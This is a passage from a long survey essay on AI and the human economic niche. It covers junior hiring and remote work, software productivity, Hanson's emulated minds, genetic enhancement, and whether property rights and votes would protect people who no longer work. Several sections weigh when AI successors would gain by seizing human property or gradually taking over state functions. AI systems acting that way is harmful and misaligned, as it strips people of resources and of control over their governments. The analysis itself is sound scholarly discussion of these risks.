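Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is a better explanation than AI. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and managers find it harder to train people they rarely meet, so firms whose staff work from home have a reason to hire people who already know the job. The jobs that can be done from home are largely the ones that AI can help with. Financial analysts rank high on both measures and carpenters low on both, so studies that consider only AI may attribute to it an effect of remote work.

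Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. AI exposure and remote work each predicted, on its own, a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared. They also found that firms that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer beginners.

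Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work for the table above, and it explained little of the gap that Brynjolfsson's team found. But the two studies measure somewhat different things. One counts young people in work, while the other tracks the share of new hires who are junior, and its data stop in 2025. Both explanations could be partly right. Two branches of the Federal Reserve have also reached different conclusions. The New York branch's *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) attributes 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. The St. Louis branch, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*, links about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to employers' growing demand for AI skills.

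If AI were shutting large numbers of graduates out of work, unemployment should have jumped when the class of 2026 left university. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this jump in the official American household survey. Because graduate unemployment rises every summer, they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. Like Lambert and Schindler, they found some link with remote work.

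Unemployment can stay steady while good jobs become harder to get, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed but 42% were underemployed, usually meaning that their jobs didn't require a degree. The underemployed share has been high for decades, so AI can't account for most of it.

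South Korea has a similar pattern by age. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports Bank of Korea figures that the country had 285,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, with 94% of the loss in industries highly exposed to AI. Workers in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in those industries. Korea's shrinking youth population explains some of the fall in young workers, but not why it was so concentrated in industries exposed to AI.

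In occupations exposed to competition from machines, employment has so far fallen somewhat among beginners but not among experienced workers. A firm that hires few beginners today will have fewer experienced people to promote in ten years, so the current security of experienced workers is a poor guide to how long the human niche will last.

### Software

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone, and it writes code far faster than they can. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much more software this produces by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a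 whole task alone.

| Measure | Output with all the AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at nearly every step from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code, merge it with everyone else's and decide when the product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows it. At a value that low, more code can do very little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

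A simplified version of their model, with one stage of coding and one of review, shows how strong the limit is:

finished software = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code and review both start at 1, the economy produces 1 unit of finished software. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, and adding more code beyond that has almost no effect.

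If coding and review are each paid what they add to output, reviewers' share of income rises from 50% to 89% when the amount of code doubles. As in Restrepo's model, they earn this premium only until machines can do the review too. Experienced developers are the most likely to benefit because they are the ones who can judge the code. *The Capability Transfer* reports that by September 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% below its late-2022 peak.

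Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may not have had time to discover them. They also cite research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. A human author now competes with many more books for the same readers, even if those readers would prefer hers.

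Estimates of AI's effect on programmers still vary widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program that recognises AI-written code to study 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' output by only 3.6%. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20% in early 2025. It started another experiment that August with newer tools, but decided the results were unreliable because more and more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would have understated the benefit.

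### What happens when there are other jobs to go to

All these workers live in an economy that still offers other paid work. If Estonian agencies cut their rates further, more translators will retrain or leave, and eventually the agencies will have to pay enough to keep the ones they need. The typical Estonian translator is a woman aged 36 to 50 with a language degree and more than 20 years of experience, so changing careers would be expensive for her but possible. If machines were taking over teaching, office work and shop work at the same time, agencies could cut their rates much further before she left. Jobs in other sectors also helped farm workers during the long decline of farming.

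Chess fans and sponsors mostly earn their money in other work, and it takes a very large audience to support a few dozen well-paid players. If millions of displaced office workers tried to live by performing for each other, most of them would have hardly any audience.

The employment studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so they would also miss any harm that affected both equally. If AI had halved young people's employment in every occupation, the studies would have found no gap instead of the 19% one. A loss that large would appear in total employment, which has held up so far. But as AI spreads to more occupations, researchers will have fewer unaffected workers for comparison.

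Current figures could also make the long-run outlook seem worse than it is. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. An existing firm can stop hiring within months, while the firms that will employ people in new kinds of work may take years to start and grow. On that view, the missing jobs for 22-year-olds may be an early stage of an ordinary adjustment. But that adjustment needs new work that people can do better or more cheaply than machines, and evidence from these trades can't show whether such work would exist once machines could learn every job.

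## Scenarios with emulated minds and enhanced humans

No present-day trade offers a precedent for machines that can learn every job, so some writers have tried to work out the consequences from theory. Hanson's account of ems is the most detailed. It assumes that engineers can copy a human brain before they know how to design an equally capable AI. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he says he applies standard economics to this technology and describes what would happen "if we did the least to avoid it".

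### From cheap copies to human retirement

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated mind, or em, who works as a contract lawyer and is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Each copy borrows the price of its computer and repays the loan from its fees. She keeps making copies as long as contract lawyers earn more than her minimum, so their pay falls to the lowest amount that any one capable em will accept, even if most other ems refuse to copy themselves.

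In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson breaks an em's wage into parts:

wage = cost of running the computer + training cost ÷ number of copies + extra pay needed to attract a rival em

Suppose an emulated lawyer costs $10 million to train and $1 an hour to run on a computer. If a million copies each work 10,000 hours, training adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of an hour's work. The total is still about $1 an hour, a wage human lawyers can't live on.

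An em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs a computer all day, which triples the cost of each working hour. Hanson therefore expects most em workers to be copies that work for a few hours and then end, or retire and run at a much slower, cheaper speed.

Factories today can make machines quickly, but extra machines add little without people to run them. If factories could also make workers, the whole economy could grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson estimates that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and he settles on one month in his book.

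Humans would have to retire from nearly all work at once. A few might work as servants for rich employers who want them as status symbols. Everyone else would live on their fast-growing investments, and Hanson expects people who have none to starve unless they have insurance or someone shares with them. Past societies varied in whether they made such arrangements, and he expects future ones to vary too.

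Ems would crowd together, leaving most of the land to humans, because signals take time to travel and faster minds notice shorter delays. By Hanson's figures, ems running at 16 times human speed must be within 1,000 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable lag. At a thousand times human speed, the limit is about 16 kilometres.

Hanson told MIT IDE that the em era may last only a year or two, "after which something else may happen, I know not what". A typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years, but a human who retired at 40 would still be in their early forties when it ended. Even if the whole argument is right, it describes only a year or two of comfortable retirement, which is much too short to count as a viable niche.

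### Caplan's objections and Hanson's replies

Bryan Caplan's complaint that rich retirees are not "marginalized" is partly about Hanson's choice of words. In an earlier exchange on Econlib, the two economists nearly agreed that the remaining humans could live well while far more machines earned only their subsistence. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains that he used the kind of words people used at his talks. They had complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans might own most of the em world for a while.

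Caplan finds the complaint silly. In his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), he asks whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't personally assemble cars. But those shareholders can replace the managers. If a company's managers were ems, a thousand years of their time would pass between annual meetings. In a comment under Caplan's Econlib review, Hanson told a reader to consider how little control shareholders have over public firms even today.

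The disagreement about growth is larger. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. He expects zoning, other regulations and shortages of natural resources to limit growth, and he thinks slow humans would still have to do whatever ems were bad at. If ems did arrive, he would put the chance of the economy doubling every month at what he calls a generous one in a million.

Hanson replies that a sceptic could have raised the same objection before farming or industry. Obstacles delayed those transitions but did not stop them, and a city or nation that removed the obstacles to an em economy might soon dominate the world. Caplan answers that each further increase in speed runs into new obstacles. Neither has much evidence, since Hanson extrapolates from two earlier jumps and Caplan relies on what he calls common-sense skepticism. Present experience favours Caplan, at least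 for the early stages, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

How much a person needs to save for retirement depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose a person spends $2,000 a month and their savings grow as fast as the economy. If the economy doubles every month, $2,000 of savings is enough, because it grows to $4,000 by the end of the month and the person can spend half. If growth only rises from today's 3% or so to 6% a year, the person needs $400,000. So if Caplan is right about growth, far fewer people would be the fabulously wealthy retirees he describes. Wages would probably fall more slowly too, giving people more time to save.

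Caplan also expects humans to copy the most docile people available and own the ems as slaves. Hanson answers in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that early scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would have to come from volunteers who expected good treatment, unless someone killed people against their will to scan them. He adds in his talk that an owner gains little from slavery when free workers earn only subsistence wages. Caplan points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly under threat of death. Docile ems would keep humans in control, but enslaving them would be a terrible wrong if they are conscious.

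### What long competition could select for

Hanson's ems stay recognisably human because he assumes that an operator can copy an em, pause it, erase it or change its speed, but cannot redesign it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored what might happen without that limit in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that competition among uploads and artificial agents could eliminate much of what people value, even as the survivors became more capable.

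In one of Nick Bostrom's scenarios, uploads hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs that do it better. Eventually the economy consists of programs trading with each other, and perhaps none of them is conscious. In the other, minds survive but have no fun. Humour, music, art and play may have evolved partly because they show others that a person is healthy and clever. If artificial agents could prove their abilities through reliable inspection, those that put no resources into such displays would have more left for growth.

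A slightly lower growth rate can matter over time. Suppose 99% of uploads spend a fifth of their income on music and friends, and their numbers double every five months. The other 1% spend everything on making copies and double every four months. The second group gains one doubling on the first every 20 months, so the two are equal in number after about 11 years. The first group keeps growing throughout, but its share of the population falls from 99% to half. Its members are in danger once energy or land runs short and the others can outbid them.

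Bostrom thought that a society could protect valued ways of life by changing what competition rewards, for example through taxes and subsidies. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that did not. He concluded that protection might require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. Hanson said that preventing an em world would mean looking at everybody's computer everywhere, which he called "possible, but dangerous".

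Hanson described similar selection in 1994. He expected uploads to give up "frills" that did not add enough to long-term productivity. Becoming an upload would not protect a person from this competition, because an upload who wanted evenings off would compete with others who did not.

### Enhanced people and everyone else

Genetic enhancement would change the competition much more slowly, because enhanced people have to be born and grow up. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver imagined that by 2350 about a tenth of Americans would belong to a "GenRich" class with added genes and would control the economy, the media and research. The rest, the "Naturals", would work as labourers or in low-paid services, and the two classes would eventually become separate species. GM Watch, a group that campaigns against genetic modification, describes the GenRich in *The biotechnology culture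 clash* (2006) as "a genetic aristocracy whose forebears bought their children designer genes".

Silver's Naturals still have jobs, unlike most humans in Hanson's scenario. This difference makes economic sense because the enhanced population would grow slowly. If enhanced couples had four children each, their numbers would double about every 25 years, and a million enhanced people would take 250 years to become a billion. Until then their time would be scarce, so they would leave ordinary work to Naturals, as in Noah Smith's argument about scarce compute. The argument is stronger here because enhanced people, unlike computer chips, can't be made in factories, but it fails if robots can do the ordinary work.

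Bostrom (*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, 2005) doubted that society would divide neatly into enhanced and unenhanced people. He expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with people who had none. Marriages between the groups would also mix their genes, and an unenhanced couple could enhance their own child if they could afford it.

The bioethicist Robert Sparrow thinks enhancement might not protect people for long. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) argues that if enhancements kept improving quickly, each group of enhanced people could lose out to the next in competition for important social goods. He calls this an "enhanced rat race". His lecture slides (Sparrow, 2022) describe enhancement as "one shot" because parents choose a child's genes once. Earlier slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2017) predict that every child's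 enhancements will be obsolete by the time the child is five.

In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), Sparrow argues that supporters of enhancement have to assume gene editing will improve rapidly, because safe and effective enhancement is still far beyond current technology. He does not claim that it will improve that fast, but if supporters are right that it will, they should also expect the obsolescence.

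Replies to Sparrow have questioned both halves of this argument. In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, a leading defender of enhancement, describes rapid progress as empirical speculation and cites another commentator, Schaefer, who challenges it. One practical reason to doubt rapid progress is that testing whether an edited gene makes adults more productive takes more than twenty years, because the child has to grow up first. Choosing between embryos is easier than editing them, but Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points.

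In *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?*, Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019) question whether people become obsolete when their enhancements do. Some benefits don't depend on being ahead of anyone. Ten extra years of healthy life are worth having even if next year's babies will get twenty. An enhancement's value in getting a job can depend on what others have, because an employer may compare candidates.

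History suggests that people can cope with slow change, even when competing for jobs. Average IQ test scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, so each generation did better than its parents on the same questions. Yet workers still tend to earn most in middle age, after decades of experience. The comparison is imperfect, because part of the rise may reflect schooling and familiarity with tests, and older people kept learning. But it suggests that Sparrow's problem arises only if each year's gain outweighs a year of experience.

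Who can take part in an economy also depends on how people organise it. *From Chance to Choice* (2000), by Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, makes this argument by comparing society to a group choosing a card game. If the group picks bridge, the adults enjoy themselves but young children can't play. A simpler game includes everyone but may bore the adults. Similarly, an economy that runs on written instructions excludes people who can't read, although their abilities would have been enough in a farming village.

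Enhanced people could exclude the unenhanced without disliking them or passing laws against them, just by designing workplaces, contracts and software for people like themselves. Buchanan and his co-authors argue that justice requires weighing the interest in a more productive arrangement against other people's interest in being included. Unenhanced people's niche would then depend on whether those who benefit from the arrangement agree to limit how demanding it is, or pay for help so that others can take part.

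Buchanan was more hopeful in his later book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He argued that governments would have reasons to spread enhancements that make people more productive, as they did with literacy and vaccination. This is plausible while a country's wealth depends on its people's work. If AI or ems did the work, a government would gain much less from enhancing its citizens.

### How the successors differ

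| | AI systems | Ems | Genetically enhanced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to add another worker | Minutes, if hardware is available | Minutes, if hardware is available | About 20 years |
| Connection with humans | People design them and train many of them on human writing | They begin as copies of particular people | They are other people's children and relatives |
| Physical needs | Computers, electricity, cooling and some land | Computers, electricity, cooling and some land | Food, water, housing and land |
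| Can humans join? | No, though people can use the systems | Yes, by scanning, which at first destroys the brain | Adults mostly cannot, but their future children could |

The speed of copying matters most for paid work. Unenhanced people could keep jobs for generations alongside enhanced humans, because each enhanced worker takes so long to raise. AI systems and ems can be copied quickly, so they would not leave unenhanced people that much time.

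Enhanced people would compete with everyone else for homes and farmland, but each would need about as much as an ordinary person. Ems would compete for energy instead. The world now uses about 20 terawatts. If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would reach about 1,300 terawatts after six months. The waste heat would then warm the planet roughly as strongly as all human influence on the climate so far, unless ems drew that power from sunlight the ground would have absorbed anyway. After 13 months, they would need about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. Ems might use energy more efficiently or move into space, but they would have less reason than humans to protect the living world because, as Hanson notes, they know they would survive its destruction.

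Shared ancestry gives ems a reason for sympathy that AI systems may lack. Hanson thinks ems would feel nostalgia and perhaps gratitude towards humans, "but not so much respect", much as people feel about their own ancestors. In a short assessment on Econlib (2016), Caplan expects the bond to weaken quickly, with ems developing a radically separate identity within a few of their own generations. For ems running at a thousand times human speed, a 25-year generation would take nine calendar days. A one-minute conversation with a human would last 17 hours for the em, although ems could slow down to talk.

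In 1994 Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart than between groups that mix, and he advised people to let uploads live and work among them. His later scenario, however, has humans living far from the em cities and thinking a thousand times more slowly than most ems. If his earlier reasoning is right, the distance that leaves humans most of the land also makes conflict more likely. Enhanced people would have much closer ties to unenhanced humans than ems would, because they would usually have unenhanced parents and perhaps unenhanced siblings.

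Becoming an em is the clearest way for adults to join their successors. Hanson suggests that ems' charity towards poor humans might consist mainly of offering them the chance to become ems. New ems would not need to be good workers if someone paid for their computers, and running them at 1% of the usual speed would cost about 1% as much. But the scan would destroy the brain, so many people would see it as their own death. Even if they are wrong, each person who became an em would leave the human niche smaller.

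## Whether ownership, votes and law would protect a minority that is not needed

Once successors do nearly all the work, people who do not become ems would need others to keep honouring their property titles, pensions and votes when they have little to offer in return.

### The case for a secure retirement

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most people would want a place where they could find work, buy good things cheaply and feel safe from thieves. Few would look for a nation of short, stupid, sickly people, or choose one by its answers to a values survey. Retirees would care less about work but just as much about theft. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, he thinks their respect for property matters most. If they keep the peace among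 themselves with the same law that they apply to humans, he expects human savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world.

This argument is consistent with Hanson's later point that ems who robbed humans would threaten institutions everyone relies on. If a bank emptied the accounts of customers with dementia, few of them could fight back, but other customers would wonder whether they were next and move their money.

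Matthew Barnett also expects a peaceful retirement for humans, although he doesn't expect them to stay in charge. In online discussions he has said that artificial minds and people who upgrade their own minds will probably hold most of the wealth and political influence. Other humans would have time to prepare, and would then live on their savings and welfare payments. He also expects fundamental legal reforms, which make the retirement harder to rely on because they could change property law.

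Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, set out the economic side of this view. They run Mechanize, which sells tools for automating work, and so have a commercial interest in an optimistic answer. They expect wages to collapse while most people become far better off. As evidence that the gains would reach people who don't work, they point out that social spending in rich countries has grown over the past century from less than 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35%. Much of that money goes to people who cannot easily work, such as the old and the disabled.

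By one calculation, if American GDP and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. With about 270 million adults, that would cost roughly $40 trillion a year, or about 13% of an economy ten times the size of today's. The economy could afford this, but the federal government now gets more than four fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. It would have to collect the money from the owners of AI instead.

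Barnett and colleagues compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens get a minimum pension worth over $5,700 a month. Qataris live well without doing most of the work, but their state controls the police, the borders and the gas fields that fund this, and it can deport the migrants. Humans could expect to live like Qatari citizens only if they kept similar control over AI systems. Qataris also have little say in how they are governed, and in 2024 they voted in a referendum to end elections to their national council.

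### What successors would gain or lose by taking human property

Seizing human property pays if

value of the property > lost trade + cost of overcoming resistance + damage to the takers' own property

Suppose human property is worth 100. Seizing it would end trade worth 2 a year to the successors, or 40 in total at an interest rate of 5%, and overcoming human resistance would cost 5. The successors would therefore gain 55, minus any fall in the value of their own property. If they own 10,000, a fall of 0.55% would cancel the gain. The richer they are, the smaller the loss of confidence in the law needed to make seizure unprofitable. This is the best argument for Hanson's position. But if successors were certain that the law would go on protecting them, their own property would keep its value and they would gain 55 by taking everything humans own.

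Eliezer Yudkowsky's point about Europeans and Native Americans, quoted earlier, is that trading with a group can be worth less than taking its resources. In this example, human cooperation is worth 40 and human resources are worth 100, so gains from trade alone would not protect humans. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky also rejected the hope that successors would be too rich to bother with Earth. The reasoning behind that hope is that Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so successors would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. Yudkowsky answers that Bernard Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks, though $77 is about the same fraction of his fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion.

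The best reply is that humans would be asking to keep their own property, not asking for a gift. Arnault doesn't take $77 from strangers' bank accounts, because the law would punish him and his own fortune depends on people trusting the same banks and courts. The disagreement is therefore about whether the successors' law would cover humans.

American history shows that a society can have secure property rights for some people and not others. Settlers could rely on their land titles against each other while the government took land from Native Americans, even land they formally owned. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided much of the tribes' land into individually owned plots and opened the surplus to settlers. Many families then lost their plots through debt, fraud or unpaid taxes. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. White landowners had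 little reason to fear being next, because the law treated Native Americans as a separate group, and successors could easily treat humans the same way.

AI systems that could confiscate human property might still have reasons not to. If AI systems keep improving, each generation will soon face more capable rivals. A system that helped set a precedent for taking property from the obsolete could lose its own within a few years. Rivals can also agree to respect property when nobody knows who will be strongest next, since each would rather keep what it has than gamble on taking more. Neither reason applies if a single AI system or government gains control of everything. A reader commenting on Hanson's post made a similar point, that the law would need effective ways to prevent centralised power.

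Successors might be able to push humans out without breaking the law. Suppose a family's plot of land is worth $200,000, and then a company offers $10 million for it as a site for computers. If the government taxes land at 3% of its value a year, the family's annual bill rises from $6,000 to $300,000. The family could sell, but if companies want every habitable plot just as much, the $10 million would only buy another plot with the same tax. The family could probably pay the tax if it also owned shares in those companies, but not if it owned only its home.

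### How farmers win public support

Farmers in many countries rely on political support as well as property. The OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) estimates that 54 countries, including most of the world's large economies, gave agriculture an average of $842 billion a year in 2022–24. About $624 billion went to individual producers, and more than half of that came from policies, such as tariffs, that keep domestic food prices above world prices.

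| Support for agriculture | 2000–02 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Support to producers, as a share of farm receipts | 20% | 12.6% |
| Part of this that comes from higher prices | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Total support, as a share of GDP | 1.1% | 0.89% |

Support fell as a share of farm receipts because farm output grew faster than support, but the share has since recovered a little. According to Libnanews' *Agricultural Support* (2026), the OECD's next report, which covers 56 countries, puts total support at more than $950 billion in 2025. Support rose from 17.6% of the value of production in 2023 to 19.1%.

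The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a small group can win money from a large one. Suppose a country has 50 million households and 500,000 farms, and a tariff on food moves $5 billion a year from the households to the farms. Each household loses $100 and each farm gains $10,000. Farmers will join a lobby, pay its fees and vote on the issue, while hardly anyone else will notice the cost.

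Farmers also have political advantages. Each American state has two senators, so fewer than 600,000 people in Wyoming have as many as 39 million in California. Since 1973, Congress has put farm subsidies and food aid for poor households in the same bill, which gives city politicians a reason to vote for both. When farmers blocked European roads with tractors early in 2024, the European Commission withdrew a proposal to halve pesticide use. Governments also fear food shortages, and many voters like farmers.

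Being few and productive does not always protect a group. The OECD reports that some countries, mainly India and Argentina, hold domestic prices below world prices, which costs their farmers $179 billion a year. India does this largely to keep food cheap. Argentina taxes its grain exports because its government needs the revenue and farmland cannot move abroad. A human landowner in an AI economy could be taxed for the same reasons.

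Retired humans would have some of the farmers' advantages.

| What farmers have | Would retired humans have it? |
|---|---|
| Votes | Yes, as long as elections decide who governs and AI systems cannot outvote people |
| Land | At first, although successors may want it |
| Large gains for each member at a small cost to everyone else | Probably not |
| A product that others need | Probably not |

The third row depends on who pays. If a few people or companies own most of the AI systems, each would face a very large tax bill, so they would have more reason to organise than any consumer of taxed food does. Retired people would also have strong reasons to organise, since the payments might be their whole income, and they would have far more votes. If AI systems owned the wealth, the tax on each might be tiny, but they would be less likely than shoppers to overlook it because they could read every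 line of a budget and confer with millions of copies.

Farm policy also shows that public money can fail to reach the people it is meant for. The OECD estimates that only a quarter of government subsidies for farm inputs, such as fertiliser and fuel, ends up as extra farm income. Much of the rest goes to the companies that sell them. A government that wanted to support retired people would do better to pay them directly than to subsidise something they buy from AI companies.

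### Governments that do not need their people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that votes and property would protect people much less once governments and companies no longer needed their work. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers and workers, and can threaten those organisations' hold on power through elections or revolt. A government funded by taxes on wages has to build schools, roads and courts, because healthy, educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. If its revenue came from AI profits instead, that revenue would not depend on its citizens' education.

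Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with valuable oil or minerals to have poor populations and bad governments. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. They expect AI to cause a stronger version of the problem. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and many are trying to build other industries before the oil runs out. An AI state would have neither reason to invest in its people.

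Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries rely on taxes from AI companies about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil brings in about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue.

Resource money does not settle how a government treats its people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. This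 makes Oman a weak precedent for retired humans, because a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have much less to fear from a revolt.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It saved its oil income in a public fund that is now worth more than $300,000 a person, and its people are among the healthiest and richest in the world. But it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not.

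Researchers also disagree about how common the political resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. If they are right, governments with an independent income are less likely to neglect their people than Drago and Laine suppose in *The Intelligence Curse*. But every oil state in this research needed human soldiers and officials, so the evidence cannot show what a government would do if it did not need them.

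Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve people partly because people can vote, and partly because every function of the state depends on people. Citizens pay taxes. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while a crowd overthrows the government. Judges and clerks can use their discretion when a law would be cruel. AI systems could take over all of these functions without anyone having to plan a seizure of power. Ministries would automate to save money, and armies would automate for fear of falling behind rivals that had already done so.

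The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence, much as in the retirement that Hanson and Barnett expect. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI firms outbid them for land and energy, or because companies stop making things that only people want. Kulveit and colleagues think the first could lead to the second, because people who lose economic power have less influence over politics and culture, and can then no longer defend the economic power they have left.

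They apply this reasoning to the transfers that Barnett and his co-authors rely on. People who live on government payments instead of paying taxes depend on the government, which no longer depends on them for revenue. Officials could then threaten to stop paying a region that protested. Redistribution would solve the income problem, but people would depend on the government staying friendly.

Workers could lose the power to strike even if they kept their jobs. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, takes up Imas's forecast that people will move into jobs where customers value the human. He points out that nothing much would happen if all the podcasters, craft brewers and fitness instructors stopped work. He sums up the conditions for a group to have political power as

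power = (violence or work) and coordination

Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered and illiterate to organise. Today's office workers can organise, and they benefit because truck drivers and dockers can halt the economy. About 80% of the French economy is services, but strikers in the rest can still paralyse the country. If AI systems drove the trucks and fought the wars, people could still organise but would have no essential work to withhold.

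Retired people today are the best evidence against this argument. They do little paid work, rarely strike and could not win a fight. Yet pensions are among the largest items in many national budgets, and politicians are afraid to cut them. Pensioners vote in large numbers. In the American election of 2024, about three quarters of citizens over 65 voted, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. Borretti cites pensioners as an example of how institutions might survive by inertia, which he ranks as the most likely way for his prediction to fail.

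But successors might not share working people's reasons for supporting pensions. Workers expect to grow old, and without pensions they would have to support their own parents. Pensioners have also suffered when states were in trouble. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, which wiped out most people's savings even though nobody had confiscated them. The record suggests that a group in a stable democracy can live for decades on other people's work, but the evidence comes only from human societies.

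Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out how people would react. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, each loss of influence leads to another, and nobody organises effective resistance. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives, and that movements for and against it could slow it, redirect it or split the world into regions that use it differently. People act on what they believe is coming, which is why depositors who fear a collapse can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money.

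This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline, but it doesn't show that a backlash would succeed. Timing would matter a great deal, because a general strike could force concessions while trucks and power stations need people but would achieve little afterwards. To know how much time is left, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

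### Inequality among the owners

Even if the law protects everyone's property, the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2% of the world's wealth. Many of them own no shares, and their governments may have no AI companies to tax.

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments intervened. The French economist Thomas Piketty warned in 2013 that fortunes tend to grow faster than the economy. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when owners accumulated machines faster than the workforce grew, each machine had fewer people to run it, so profits fell and wages rose. If machines can run themselves, this no longer happens. The wealth of the rich then grows faster than everyone else's because they save a larger share of their income.

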